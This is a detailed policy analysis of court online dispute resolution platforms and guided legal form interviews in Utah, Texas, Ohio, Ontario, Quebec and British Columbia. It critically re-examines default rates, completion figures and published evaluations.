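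The threat of default did get some defendants to take part. *Usability Evaluation of Utah's ODR Platform Provides Insights for Developing Accessible Tools* (Shack, 2020) reports early data showing that 36% of defendants in the pilot registered, and that half of those cases ended in a settlement or with the plaintiff dropping the claim. That is a high participation rate for a court platform, and several times Ohio's rate without a penalty. It supports the HiiL staff who wanted a court's backing. But nearly two thirds of defendants still didn't register, and they faced default.

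Himonas noted that only ten cases had been excused from the platform and concluded that people wanted to use it. A simpler explanation is that people didn't ask to be excused because they had never noticed the platform.

It is also unclear how well defendants did once they took part. Himonas said that the average settlement was 5% higher than the original claim, which may reflect court fees or interest, though Vogt's report doesn't break the figure down. The owner of Action Rent to Own told The Markup that she often accepted less than the debt, and sometimes payments as low as $10 a month. The Pew Charitable Trusts report that defendants who respond in Utah's district courts often end up owing far more than the claim because of attorney fees and damages. A higher participation rate is worth having only if people who take part do at least as well as they would have by staying away.

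### The usability tests and the slow repair

Utah's court administrators asked outsiders to find out what was going wrong. In *The Utah Online Dispute Resolution Platform*, Butler, Mauet and colleagues (2020) watched people try to use the platform. They recruited low-income residents of Pima County, Arizona, whose backgrounds matched national data on people who borrow from non-bank lenders. Participants started with the paper summons, then had to reach the website on a phone, register, open a chat, share documents, negotiate a payment plan and sign the agreement. The team tested the existing platform, held three design workshops, and then tested a redesigned version. Sixteen people took part in the two rounds of testing.

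Test participants had serious trouble at several stages, beginning with the move from the summons to the website. Butler and colleagues warned that these problems could keep real users from entering the process at all. Their redesign put information about the platform where readers would see it first. They also recommended a shorter web address, a QR code, simpler registration and clearer explanations of people's legal options.

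A test with sixteen people can show that a web address is too hard to type, but it is far too small to estimate how many defendants the address stopped. Such a test probably understates the problem, because participants know there is a website to find, whereas Thompson did not know the platform existed.

The report, published in September 2020, recommended that Utah make the changes before extending the platform across the state. Himonas told Law360 that the court was eager to make them. But the new summons didn't appear until 12 February 2022, after Utah had already extended the platform. Iron County Justice Court switched to the platform in September 2021, according to its *Small Claims* page, the same month that Thompson received the old summons. The new summons had a shorter address, a QR code and a phone number for the court, but it still didn't mention the platform until the third page.

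All of these repairs could be made by editing a form, without new software. Every defendant served during those 17 months received a document that the court had good reason to think would confuse people, and the court could still enter a default judgment against those who got confused and didn't respond.

In November 2026, Utah Courts listed 48 courts that use the system, up from 29 when The Markup investigated. The web address is down to 16 characters. The maximum claim has risen from $11,000 in 2019 to $20,000, so a defendant who misses the instruction can lose more money. Defendants must still register within 14 days "or you will lose automatically". Someone who misses the deadline has 15 days from the judgment to ask the court to undo it, and must explain the delay if they ask later.

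Registration is still easy to get wrong. Defendants have to type their name exactly as it appears on the summons, even if the plaintiff misspelled it, and pick the right court from a list in which Salt Lake City and Salt Lake County are separate entries. The page explains both problems and gives an email address for help, but only defendants who reach the site will see this.

Scams are a newer difficulty. The same page opens with a warning about fraudulent text messages that seem to come from the courts and ask for payment through links or QR codes. A defendant who heeds it may be wary of a real summons with a QR code. *Want Your Court Communications to Be Accessible?* (Feinstein, 2023) describes focus groups in New Hampshire and Texas that looked at sample court notices and websites. Participants often began by checking whether the site was a scam. Some said they would contact the court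 before following the instructions, which suggests that a phone number on the notice would be useful.

### Collin County's late invitation

The Collin County platform lost most of its potential users before anyone told them about it. The judge who proposed it hoped more people would take part in their cases if they didn't have to come to the courthouse. The court had heard that others struggled with voluntary platforms, so it made this one compulsory unless a party had a reason not to use it. *Online Dispute Resolution for Debt and Small Claims Cases* (Shestowsky and Shack, 2022) followed the cases through a year-long pilot.

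| Stage | Cases | Share of claims filed |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff filed a claim | 2,148 | 100% |
| Defendant filed an answer | 698 | 32% |
| Clerk marked the case for the platform | 422 | 20% |
| Case reached the platform | 341 | 16% |
| At least one side did something there | 170 | 8% |
| Both sides did something there | 81 | 4% |

The 81 cases are 24% of those on the platform, 12% of those with an answer and 4% of all those filed. Any of these could be called the participation rate, but only the last fits the court's aim of getting more defendants to respond.

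More defendants were lost at the first step, filing an answer, than at any other. In 1,450 cases the defendant never filed one. The court told defendants about the platform, an easier way to respond, by email, text or letter only after they had answered. Neither the summons nor the court's website mentioned it. As Shestowsky and Shack point out, an option that defendants don't know about can't affect whether they answer.

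Defaults did fall slightly. The year before, the court recorded 700 of them in 3,510 claims, or 20%, and in the pilot year 383 in 2,148, or 18%. Anyone who looked only at those two numbers might credit the platform. But the invitation went out too late to have caused the fall, and during the pandemic the courthouse closed for over two months and sheriff's deputies delivered few small claims papers. (This is also why many of the 1,450 unanswered cases hadn't ended in default. Some defendants may never have received the papers.)

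The next cases were lost because, for about the first half of the pilot, a case couldn't go onto the platform unless the court had email addresses for both sides, and courts often don't have one for the defendant. Data errors kept out another 81 cases that the clerk had approved, and a limit of one participant per side excluded about 30 more.

In debt cases on the platform, the missing party was often the creditor, although discussions of participation usually assume it is the defendant. Lawyers represented the creditor in all but one of these cases, but they took any action on the platform in only 34% of them. Large law firms tended to file everything from one central email address, and until March 2020 the platform could send messages only to that address, so the lawyer in charge of a case might never have heard that the defendant was online and waiting. Both sides took part in only 19%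 of debt cases on the platform, compared with 48% of small claims cases.

Cases in which both sides took part ended before trial about as often as others did. Of the 70 that had finished, 51 (73%) ended before trial, compared with 76% in the year before the pilot, when the court offered mediation in person, and 69% of cases that reached the platform but where at least one side didn't use it. With only 70 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 62% to 83%, so the platform could have had a modest effect in either direction. People also chose whether to take part, which makes the groups hard to compare.

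Shestowsky and Shack are more hopeful, concluding that the platform would probably settle as many cases as in-person mediation if more people used it. That is possible, and the platform was convenient for those who reached it, since 72% of the recorded activity took place outside court hours. But people who get through five stages of attrition may well be unusually keen to settle, and additional users might be less so.

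None of the platform's users answered the survey, so the evaluation has no data on what they thought. Ten people who hadn't used the platform did answer, and nine of them said they had never received information about it, although the court had in theory ordered them to use it.

### Franklin County's postcard

Franklin County's platform has the best reputation of the three, largely because of one study. The municipal court in Columbus offered the platform to people whom the city's income tax office was suing. Many of them didn't dispute the tax and wanted to pay in instalments, but without the platform they had to ring the city or find its lawyer in a courthouse corridor before the trial to arrange this. The court enclosed a postcard about the platform with the summons. A defendant who logged in could offer a lump sum or a payment plan, or dispute the bill, and the city's lawyers replied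 by message. Using the platform was optional, and defendants who didn't use it kept their trial date.

*Platform Procedure* (Prescott and Sanchez, 2019) compared tax cases with other small claims in the same court, using a difference-in-differences design. Its main result is an odds ratio of 0.53, meaning that the platform cut the odds of default in tax cases nearly in half. Prescott and Sanchez calculate that this lowered the default rate by 14.4 percentage points.

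Their own table of closed cases shows something much smaller.

| | Tax cases before | Tax cases after | Other cases before | Other cases after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed cases | 1,815 | 1,616 | 2,853 | 2,671 |
| Ended in default | 886 | 733 | 1,331 | 1,247 |
| Default rate | 48.8% | 45.4% | 46.7% | 46.7% |

The default rate fell by about 3.5 percentage points in tax cases and didn't change in other cases. Before the launch, 886 tax cases ended in default and 929 ended in other ways, so the odds of default were 0.95. After the launch, the counts were 733 and 883, and the odds were 0.83. The odds ratio is therefore 0.87, which is also the difference-in-differences estimate because the odds in other cases didn't change. Prescott and Sanchez report the same number in a footnote as the result without any controls for time, and it is only weakly significant.

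The gap between 0.87 and 0.53 comes from those controls. The main model adjusts for the month and year of filing, and lets the default rates in tax cases and in other cases follow separate curves. It then measures how far the default rate in tax cases fell below its curve after the launch. This would be the right approach if defaults in tax cases had been rising and the platform had brought them down. But the data begin less than ten months before the launch, which is too short a period to fit a curve reliably, and the result depends heavily on where the curve would have gone after the launch.

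About 27% of the cases filed after the launch were still open. When Prescott and Sanchez counted all of these as defaults, the ratio changed to 0.45, and when they counted none, it changed to 0.63. They got similar results with a different type of model and with simpler trends. These checks are reassuring about the open cases but less so about the trends, because the large effect appears only when the model includes trends.

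Usage gives another way to test the headline. Of the 2,205 people in tax cases filed after the launch, 134 (6%) used the platform. Ninety of their cases had closed, and 20 of those ended in default. At most, using the platform prevented defaults in the other 70, which would have lowered the default rate across the 1,616 closed cases by 4.3 percentage points. It is more realistic to assume that, without the platform, users would have defaulted as often as tax defendants did before the launch. About 44 of the 90 would then have defaulted, so the platform prevented about 24 defaults, or 1.5 points. Even this estimate may be too high, since people who logged in were probably less likely to default anyway.

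So most of a 14-point fall would have to come from people who never used the platform. Prescott and Sanchez call this puzzling and a possible reason for caution. They suggest the postcard might have made the court seem more approachable, or prompted people to negotiate with the city in some other way. If so, the postcard was the useful part, and another court could try one without buying software. Nobody seems to have tested the postcard on its own, though doing so would be cheap.

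A second opinion would also be useful because Prescott co-founded the company that makes the platform and owns shares in it, and Sanchez managed the court's small claims division. They disclose both facts and, unlike many evaluators, published the counts needed to check their result. The court has published a third set of numbers, quoted by The Markup, which show a fall from 54% to 44% in tax cases. That comparison has no control group, and its starting point is 5 percentage points higher than the study's.

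Franklin County's platform probably reduced defaults by a few percentage points at most. It posed little risk to anyone, because people who ignored the postcard were no worse off than before. But after the launch, nearly half of the closed tax cases still ended in default.

### Notices people can act on

A defendant has to receive the notice, believe it, understand that it requires them to act, and be able to do so. Courts have concentrated on the last step because it happens on a screen, but improvements there, such as a shorter web address, don't fix problems with the earlier steps. The National Consumer Law Center (2019), which represents consumers' interests in debt cases, advised courts to look at delivery before launching a platform, since some defendants default because the papers never reach them. It added that many courts don't make creditors file basic information about the debt,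 so a person may get the summons and not recognise what it is about.

Email seems a particularly poor way to deliver the first notice. In Michigan, which has a statewide platform, an official estimated that 65% of eligible cases never got through the process because the other party didn't register. The Markup reported that often nobody had a correct email address for them, and some plaintiffs made one up. Of the 26 people in Feinstein's focus groups, 13 wanted to hear about a lawsuit by post, six by phone, five by text message and one by email. The sample is small and comes from a few towns, but the participants had incomes and education typical of people who go to court without a lawyer. Their answers suggest putting the instruction on the first page of the summons and following it with a text or call.

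### What silence should cost

Utah was the only place The Markup examined where failing to register on the platform could bring an automatic default judgment. Elsewhere, the case went to an ordinary hearing, which gives defendants another chance but also lets both sides ignore the platform, as they mostly do. In New Mexico, only 2.4% of the 6,770 cases filed through the statewide platform were settled on it. Auditors called it "ineffective and inefficient", and the state suspended it in July 2021. In Stanislaus County, California, two of the 700 cases entered in the last half of 2021 settled. One Florida circuit did much better, with settlements in about 40% of 1,800 cases in a year.

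Traffic courts report the best results. In Fort Collins, Colorado, 411 of the 414 traffic cases entered into the platform in a year were resolved there. The stakes are low and the disputes are simple. But these figures don't show how many drivers never had their cases entered.

The European Union ran the largest voluntary scheme, its ODR platform, from 2016 until closing it in July 2025. Consumers could use the platform to complain about an online purchase and invite the trader to agree on an independent body to handle the dispute. Traders had little reason to accept, and if they ignored the invitation for 30 days, the complaint lapsed. The platform had between two and three million visits a year, but by the European Commission's count only about 200 cases a year reached a dispute resolution body.

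Low use of a voluntary platform wastes money and perhaps some of the plaintiff's time, but when the platform is compulsory, defendants who don't find it lose money through default judgments. A court could therefore reasonably make participation voluntary at first, measure how many defendants reach the site, and consider a penalty only when nearly everyone who receives the papers can access it. Utah instead attached the penalty at launch and tested the summons a year and a half later. It could also keep its 14-day deadline but give defendants who miss it a trial date instead of a judgment. That would lose some of the five weeks saved, but someone like Thompson would get the date and place she had looked for.

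### When the same companies file most of the cases

Five payday lenders filed 83% of the cases in West Valley City between September 2018 and January 2021. By the time Action Rent to Own sued Thompson, it had filed 363 cases through the platform there. Its staff had to learn the system only once and found every later case easier, while Thompson had 14 days to learn it for a single case, starting from page three. Any new procedure favors repeat users to some degree, so a court that changes its procedure to help beginners has to make their part much simpler than it was before.

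In a 2020 law review article, Himonas and a co-author acknowledged the fear that the platform would become a pipeline for payday lenders, but found no sign in the data that it gave these lenders an advantage. The Markup's split between businesses and individuals now looks like such a sign, at least in West Valley City. Its reporters also found dozens of cases in which lenders asked for a default judgment immediately after the 14 days ran out. Chris Peterson, a law professor at the University of Utah, expects cheaper lawsuits to lead high-interest lenders to file more of them. McCullagh doubts it and thinks they "were doing it anyway". The default rates can't settle that disagreement, because they don't show how many suits the lenders would have filed without the platform.

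Lenders' interests partly align with their customers' here. Prescott and Sanchez argue that a plaintiff who could win by default still has a reason to negotiate, because a judgment brings in no money until someone collects on it. Utah courts issued more than 385,000 judgments in debt cases from 2013 to 2020, and The Pew Charitable Trusts report that debtors had paid fewer than half of them in full. A lender might well do better with $50 a month that actually arrives. The owner of Action Rent to Own says she urges everyone she speaks with to log in. But a lender who can get a judgment after two weeks has little need to chase people who haven't logged in, and Columbus's tax office was unusual in that taxpayers were already asking it for payment plans.

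Courts that run these platforms should therefore publish default rates separately for frequent plaintiffs and for individuals. The overall rate showed the problem in West Valley City because businesses filed nearly all the cases. In a court where businesses filed half the cases, the same 16-point rise in the default rate for their suits would have raised the overall rate by 8 points, and a fall in defaults in other cases could have hidden the rise completely.

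## Asking the questions: how well guided interviews produce correct forms

People who reach a guided interview still have to answer it correctly, and court forms are hard enough that many people fail to complete the paper version correctly. *A Guide for Field Testing Court Forms & Self-Help Material* (Karis, 2021) describes an English application for reduced court fees that came with 37 pages of instructions. People made about 500,000 applications a year, and around 75% failed because applicants misunderstood the legal language and sent the wrong evidence. Guided interviews should reduce such errors, but operators usually count the documents their interviews produce without checking how many are correct. The evidence that interviews are easier to use is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they produce correct forms.

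### Turning a form into questions

Court forms use the categories of lawyers and clerks, which an interview has to replace with questions about facts a layperson knows. *Court Form Accessibility* (Salyzyn, Burkell and colleagues, 2025) studied Ontario's Form 8, which people use to ask a family court for child support, parenting time, a share of property or a divorce combined with any of these. The form asks for an "address for service", and one tester wondered whether this meant a workplace. The guided version asks for a mailing address "so the court can send you mail".

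Many legal concepts need more than one question. Form 8 has a box for details of the order a person wants the court to make. For someone who wants child support, the guided version asks twelve questions instead, such as how much they earn in a year and when the payments should start.

To write those questions, the designer has to know which facts a judge will care about, and legislation doesn't always list them. *JusticeBot* (Westermann and Benyekhlef, 2023) describes building an interview for landlords and tenants in Quebec. The team read decisions about bedbugs and found that judges asked whether the landlord had acted quickly and whether the tenant had cooperated, though neither test is in the legislation.

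The order of the questions determines how many of them each person sees. In Quebec, a landlord can ask to end a lease if the tenant is more than three weeks late with the rent, or is frequently late and this causes the landlord serious harm. In JusticeBot, landlords see the question about harm only if they have already said that the tenant is frequently late. Questions that rule people out belong near the start, so that those people learn early that the interview can't help them.

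Help text works best beside the question it explains, usually as a definition that the user clicks to open. But people click only when they know they are confused, so help text doesn't help someone who misunderstands a word without realizing it.

The designer also has to decide which answers should end the interview and send the person to a human. It makes sense to stop when the rules don't cover the person's facts, or when the person answers "don't know" to a question that affects the result. But an interview that stops too readily helps hardly anyone, and a referral does little for someone who can't get a free lawyer. British Columbia's Solution Explorer leads straight to a body that can decide the dispute, but few other interviews do.

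### A lodger who says he is a tenant

In an invented country, tenants are entitled to two months' written notice and can stay until a court orders them out. Lodgers, who rent a room in the landlord's home and share a kitchen or bathroom with the landlord, are entitled only to reasonable notice, and the landlord can evict them without a court order.

Daniel pays $150 a week for the back bedroom of a retired teacher's house and cooks in her kitchen. On Monday 1 June 2026 she tells him to leave within two weeks. He opens a guided interview and answers "Yes" to the question "Are you a tenant?" because he pays rent. The software tells him that his landlord must give him two months' written notice and then go to court, so he stops looking for another room. On 15 June the teacher changes the locks, as the law allows, and he has nowhere to sleep.

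The software gave Daniel accurate information about tenants, and a lawyer who checked its rules would find nothing wrong. The error was in his input, and the fault lies with the question, which asked him for a legal conclusion about his status when he needed the interview to work that out. A pop-up definition of "tenant" probably wouldn't have helped, since he thought he knew what the word meant.

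The designer can ask for the underlying facts instead.

| Question | Daniel's answer | Where other answers lead |
|---|---|---|
| Does the person you pay rent to live in the same building? | Yes | "No" leads to the rules for tenants; "Sometimes" ends the interview with a referral |
| Do you share a kitchen, bathroom or living room with them? | Yes | "No" leads to the rules for tenants |
| Were they already living there when you moved in? | Yes | "No" ends the interview with a referral, because he may have started out as a tenant |

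Daniel can answer all three questions without knowing any law, and the software now gives him the rules for lodgers. But if an agency collected his rent, he might answer "No" to the first question and get the wrong rules again. A designer who watched a few lodgers use the interview would probably notice this and change the wording.

Extra questions also make some people give up. Suppose 1,000 people start an interview with 20 questions, and 1% of those who reach each question quit there. About 818 finish. If 50 of the 1,000 are lodgers and half of them call themselves tenants, about 20 of the people who finish get the wrong rules and 798 get the right ones. Replacing one question with three brings the total to 22, and about 802 people finish, all with the right rules on this point.

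The change raises the number of correct results by only four, but it matters more than that because the 20 people with the wrong rules might lose their homes by relying on them. The 16 additional people who gave up are no worse informed than when they started, and can still look for help elsewhere.

Branching prevents most of these losses. Only people who live in the same building as their landlord need the second and third questions. If there are 100 of them, the other 900 people answer 20 questions as before, and the change loses one or two people instead of 16. Designers should therefore worry more about how many questions each person has to answer than about how many the whole interview contains.

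The 1% is an assumption, and real losses probably vary widely between questions. People can easily say whether they share a kitchen, but explaining why they should get custody of a child is much harder.

### What Ontario's pathways made easier

Community Legal Education Ontario (CLEO), a non-profit that produces legal information for the public, built its family law "guided pathways" with the province's Ministry of the Attorney General. Salyzyn and colleagues studied them in partnership with CLEO, using an approach based on functional literacy, the ability to use information to complete a task. Most people can read the word "address" on a form but may not know whether to give their own, their former partner's or the court's, and the court's is harder to find.

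To rate the difficulty of each task, the researchers used a 2005 guide by Evetts and Gauthier. It classifies tasks partly by how a person gets from the question to the answer:

| What the person has to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Locate one piece of information | Give the landlord's address |
| Cycle between several pieces | Go back and forth between a form and its instructions |
| Integrate them by comparing | Check working hours against a table to see whether they qualify for a benefit |
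| Generate an answer | Explain how they arrived at the rent reduction they want |

The rating also depends on how abstract the answer is, how many items it needs, whether the person has to infer anything, and whether the wording invites a plausible wrong answer. In 2016 some of the same researchers rated more than 280 tasks in four Ontario court forms. When they later watched people try to fill in forms, the ratings predicted most of the trouble, but several people struggled with tasks the ratings had not flagged.

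In 2019 a team at CLEO that included lawyers, design analysts and students used the guide to find and revise difficult questions in three pathways. The team thought the method suited interviews well, although it took a lot of time to learn. The evidence that the revisions worked is weak, because the user data cover only the period after the revisions.

The researchers then asked 19 undergraduates to complete Form 8 for a fictional person while thinking aloud. Some used the ordinary fillable PDF and others the guided pathway.

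| Trouble with the PDF | Change in the pathway | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Several people thought a claim for "costs" covered moving expenses or general financial support, when it means legal costs | A definition linked to each claim | People opened the definitions repeatedly while choosing claims |
| People tried to fill in a section meant for the court clerk | The section doesn't appear | The problem disappeared |
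| A grid sorted claims by court and statute | A single list, limited to claims that could apply | People chose claims without the same confusion |
| Some weren't sure who was the "applicant" and who the "respondent", though all got it right in the end | "Your information" and "your partner's information" | No difficulty |
| People wrote little or nothing in the boxes for facts and details | Specific questions, with advice on how to answer | Fuller answers, but some people still didn't know how much to write |
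| Legal terms had no explanation | Definitions and "learn more" boxes | Some people still didn't understand terms such as "prejudgment interest" |
| The form took a long time | Fewer irrelevant questions | People still found it long |

The pathway worked best where the PDF showed people irrelevant material or used a legal term with a simple equivalent. It did less well where the law was complicated. "Arbitration" has no plain synonym, and software with a fixed set of questions can't tell a particular parent which parts of a long marriage a judge needs to hear about. A lawyer would ask follow-up questions and leave out what the judge doesn't need. CLEO and researchers in Montreal are now studying whether generative AI could improve the pathways.

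Data from real users point to the same weak spot, the section about the details of their claims. Between September 2019 and June 2020, 1,162 people used the Form 8 pathway and exited it properly. Of these, 927 (80%) completed the form, including 607 in one session. The other 320 needed more than one session, and 284 of them had ended their first session in that section. The system didn't record which question they had reached, so CLEO couldn't tell from these data which wording to change.

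The 80% completion rate is probably much too high, because the data leave out everyone who closed the browser before finishing. People who give up in frustration seem particularly likely to do that. If another 1,162 people had done so, the true rate would have been 40%. Salyzyn and colleagues acknowledge this gap in the data, and CLEO has since started collecting more.

Salyzyn and colleagues conclude that guided pathways can significantly reduce complexity, and the comparison with the PDF supports this for several sources of confusion. But they report no error rate for either version, and longer answers may be better or may include more that harms the person's case. The students were also fluent in English and were not ending a marriage themselves. Their education was less unusual than it might seem, since about two thirds of self-represented people in Canada have a degree or college diploma,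 but a parent in the middle of a separation would probably find the same questions harder.

### JusticeBot and words the law leaves vague

Some legal concepts are hard to break down into facts. No statute defines how many late payments make a Quebec tenant "frequently late", so JusticeBot shows landlords summaries of real decisions, up to five that found frequent lateness and up to five that did not, and asks them to judge for themselves. In one case, a judge found that seven late payments in 12 months were enough, while in another, two in three months were not.

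Westermann and Benyekhlef chose this approach because earlier attempts to predict judges' decisions with machine learning had worked poorly. They admit that a user who judges wrongly may get inaccurate information. Landlords who want a tenant out also have a motive to read the examples in their own favor. The examples don't settle every case either. A tenant who was late in four of the last six months has the same rate of late payment as the one who was late in two of three, but over a longer period. It might be safer to ask how many payments were late in the past year and then show the closest cases, so that users can see how vague the law is.

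At the end, JusticeBot lists the outcomes of cases in which judges gave the same answers as the user. This helps because the formal rule can mislead. For example, some judges who could have ended a lease for frequently late rent instead ordered the tenant to pay on the first of each month. Users can also go back and change an answer to see what difference it makes.

JusticeBot opened in July 2021 with help from Quebec's housing tribunal, and almost 90% of its users came from the tribunal's website. By May 2023 people had used it more than 20,000 times. The tribunal received 930,000 phone calls in 2021–22 alone, so most people with a question were evidently still getting help in other ways.

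When JusticeBot asked about their problem, 52% of tenants and 52% of landlords chose "Other". Either JusticeBot didn't cover their problem, which calls for new legal content, or they didn't recognise it in the list, which calls for a better label. Westermann and Benyekhlef argue that people whose problems fell outside the system lost little, because they spent an average of only 30 seconds on the site. Thousands also typed in what they had wanted to ask, which told the team what to add. Turning someone away after 30 seconds is certainly better than giving them the wrong rules, but an interview that covers under half of its visitors' problems, as they see them, is far from replacing the phone line.

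Only 35 people filled in the survey at the end, from 20,000 uses, so their answers can't represent everyone. About 22 of them said JusticeBot had given them the information they needed to understand their situation, and about 31 would recommend it. Westermann and Benyekhlef take the second number to mean that even people without an answer found the tool useful. That may be true, but people also tend to rate free services generously. Nobody checked whether the users had judged their own cases correctly.

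The Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Un robot répondra à vos questions en matière de consommation* (2023) mentions plans to add large language models to JusticeBot. One use JusticeBot's builders had suggested was matching users' own descriptions of their problems to the right set of questions, which might help some of those who chose "Other".

### Counting documents and checking them

The American interviews built with A2J Author are older and have reached far more people. LawHelp Interactive, a national server run by the non-profit Pro Bono Net, hosts them for legal aid organisations. Most published figures show how often the interviews are used.

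| Place | Count of use | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| New York | More than 1.5 million sets of papers from 21 interviews | Over 93% of about 6,000 written comments were positive |
| Arkansas | 12,255 simple divorce petitions created in 2014 | None |
| Michigan | Not needed for the comparison | People who filed with the interview's forms got divorced as often as people with lawyers, and sooner |

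The New York count comes from New York State Courts' *One Automated Form at a Time*, and Frank reports the other figures. None of them is an error rate. Frank also writes that New York's interviews reduce errors and rejected filings, relying on Klempner's *The Case for Court-Based Document Assembly Programs* (2014), but gives no rejection rate from before or after the interviews were introduced. Klempner was chief counsel of the court programme that made them. The claim is plausible because software can prevent users from printing a form with an empty box, but users can still enter wrong answers.

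The Arkansas count may include repeat petitions and petitions that were never filed. People in the state filed 14,383 divorces without property or children that year. Frank infers that more than 85% of them probably came from the interview, but this assumes that people filed nearly every petition they created and created only one each. In Ontario, 36% of users started the form more than once. If a third of the Arkansas petitions were repeats or were never filed, the share would be 57%.

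Dividing CALI's national count of documents by its count of people doesn't give a completion rate either, because some interviews produce several documents, others only give information, and some people run the same interview twice.

Michigan's 2015 evaluation is the most useful of these because it followed cases through the courts. It compared divorces filed with forms from the Michigan Legal Help website, divorces filed by lawyers, and divorces filed by people who had neither. The result seems to conflict with the Philadelphia divorce trial, where self-help fell far short of a lawyer, but that trial also counted the many people who never filed, while the Michigan comparison included only people who had. People with complicated divorces are also more likely to hire a lawyer, which would make the lawyers' cases slower. The Michigan result suggests that the forms were good enough for the people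 who filed them, but it doesn't show how many people started the interview and never filed.

Court Forms Online, a Massachusetts site built by Suffolk University's law school, appears to have no published evaluation of completion, rejected filings or errors. Courts could collect this data fairly cheaply by recording whether each filing came from an interview and why the clerk rejected it. They would benefit too, since a faulty filing can lead to several more exchanges with the same person, according to the Filing Fairness Project's *Forms & Filing Processes*.

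### Watching people answer

Some of the Ontario students who misread "costs" showed no sign of difficulty, so they would have had no reason to mention the word in a survey about which parts were hard. They were also asking for the wrong thing, since a person who ticks "costs" to recover moving expenses hasn't asked for those expenses. A lawyer reviewing the form could easily miss the problem, because to a lawyer the word has only one meaning in that context. The researchers found it by listening to people explain their choices.

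When users were asked in the survey at the end of the Ontario pathway which part had been most difficult, their most common answers were versions of "none" and "nothing". One user admitted to "a bit of blind faith" that the documents would be right.

Karis recommends a simple procedure for testing Massachusetts court forms, which also works for online forms. The participant reads a short story about a person with a legal problem and fills in the form for that person while thinking aloud. The researcher doesn't help, but asks questions such as how a plaintiff differs from a defendant. Afterwards, a court employee decides whether the court would accept the form. The designers revise and test again until no new major problems appear. For the English fee application, this kind of work took four months and 11 revisions, and cut the instructions from 37 pages to 12.

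A court might well accept a form in which Daniel called himself a tenant, so testers should also compare the finished form with the facts of the story. The story has to describe the bedroom and the shared kitchen without using the word "lodger", which would give away the answer. Karis gives similar advice, and warns that supplying all the facts makes the task easier than it is in real life. Several of Ontario's real users complained about having to remember dates, which the students didn't have to do because the dates were in their story.

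Watching people with real cases would be more realistic, but Salyzyn and colleagues decided against it because they would have had to let people make mistakes that could damage their rights. Anything said in front of the researchers might also have been available to the other side in court. Paying lawyers to repair the forms afterwards would have exceeded the study's budget.

In July, CLEO (2026) was recruiting people who need to complete Form 8 for a study of how well the pathways help. It offered those who finish the study up to two hours with a family lawyer to help complete the form. The participation agreement is labelled "RCT", which suggests a randomised controlled trial. If the lawyers record what they have to correct, the study could provide the error rate that the earlier research lacked.

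## From advice to a binding decision: British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal

Someone who finishes CLEO's pathway in Ontario still has to take the form to a court. In British Columbia, the guided interview leads into the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a public body that can issue a binding decision on the same dispute. The tribunal opened in 2016 for condominium disputes and added small claims a year later. Its monthly statistics are good evidence of what happens to disputes once people file them, but much weaker evidence about the people who use the interview and never file.

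### One unpaid bill

Ruth, an invented potter, sells a used kiln for $2,400 to a buyer who collects it and doesn't pay. She starts with the Solution Explorer, the tribunal's guided interview, which is free and doesn't ask for her name. The Legal Education Foundation, a British charity, published a walk-through from about 2017 that follows an unpaid seller, so this example uses the questions the tribunal asked then.

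The software first warns her to check that she isn't too late to claim. It asks whether she is the buyer or the seller, what the issue is, and what kind of payment problem she has. When she answers that the buyer hasn't paid, she gets a two-page document on why buyers don't pay and what she can do about it. The software later asks whether the buyer is bankrupt, whether she sold goods or services, and whether her contract lets her take the kiln back. She can then demand the full amount, invite the buyer to negotiate, or drop the matter. She chooses to demand the full amount, and the software drafts a polite letter for her to send.

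The buyer ignores the letter, so Ruth applies to the tribunal. She pays a fee, which the tribunal waives for people on low incomes. Staff now look at her case for the first time. The buyer gets a formal notice with a deadline. If he ignores the notice too, Ruth can ask for a default decision, in which a tribunal member will generally assume that he is liable.

Suppose the buyer replies that the kiln never got hot enough. He and Ruth can exchange offers on a private negotiation platform without help from staff. If he offers $1,500 and she refuses, a human case manager tries to help them agree. A tribunal member can turn an agreement into an enforceable order, and the tribunal usually refunds the fees of people who settle at either stage. If Ruth and the buyer still disagree, each uploads evidence and arguments, and a member with legal training decides the case. The member normally doesn't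 speak to either of them, but can hold a video hearing if the case needs one. Ruth can enforce the decision like a court order, but the tribunal won't collect the money for her.

| Step | Who or what does the work | How the dispute can end there |
|---|---|---|
| Solution Explorer | Software | The user leaves with information or a letter |
| Application and response | The parties, with staff checking the application | Withdrawal, refusal or a default decision |
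| Negotiation | The parties | Agreement |
| Facilitation | A case manager | Agreement, which can become an order |
| Decision | A tribunal member | Binding order |

Only the Solution Explorer gives automated advice, and it follows a decision tree without any AI. People do most of the work in the later steps, through websites. Much of the platform runs on ordinary office software and Salesforce, a common customer database, according to HiiL's *Case study One Stop Shop BC Civil Resolution Tribunal* (2022). Most of the tribunal's spending goes to staff. Salaries and benefits made up 83% of its $14.6 million in expenses, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report*. Each dispute it closed cost an average of $2,109, and fees covered about 4% of expenses.

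### Which disputes, and when a lawyer can appear

The tribunal hears small claims of up to $5,000 and disputes of any size in strata corporations, through which condominium owners run their buildings. It also hears disputes in incorporated societies and cooperatives, some vehicle accident claims, and claims about intimate images shared without consent. In March 2026 the maximum damages for an intimate image claim rose from $5,000 to $75,000.

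The tribunal's powers keep changing. The Civil Resolution Tribunal told users that the province's Supreme Court had held on 30 October 2025 that claims over delayed and cancelled flights belong to a federal agency. In December, *Why a BC Tribunal can once again be used to sue airlines* (Bulmer, 2026) reported that a newer court ruling allows passengers to bring these claims to the tribunal again. After each change, somebody has to revise the questions in the Solution Explorer that tell users whether the tribunal can help them. Without revision, a version that was correct in September 2025 would have been wrong about flights in November.

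Outside vehicle accident claims, people have to represent themselves unless the tribunal lets them use a lawyer, according to *CRT 101*, a guide by the law firm AHBL. The rule removes the most obvious advantage a richer party could buy, but it also means that people who write badly or don't know what to ask for normally have no lawyer to help them.

### The people who leave after the Solution Explorer

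People used the Solution Explorer 35,146 times in the year to March 2025, and the tribunal received 8,806 applications. In its annual report, the tribunal says 25% of explorations led to a claim, "suggesting many people were able to resolve their disputes independently". Some surely did, perhaps because the other party paid after getting a letter. But the figures would be the same if most of the people who didn't file a claim had given up.

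A breakdown by type of dispute makes the tribunal's interpretation harder to accept.

| Type of dispute | Explorations | Applications | Applications per 100 explorations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small claims | 20,596 | 5,737 | 28 |
| Strata | 6,776 | 977 | 14 |
| Motor vehicle injury (accidents before May 2021) | 1,780 | 1,338 | 75 |
| Accident benefits and responsibility | 3,970 | 451 | 11 |
| Societies and cooperatives | 909 | 81 | 9 |
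| Intimate images | 1,115 | 222 | 20 |
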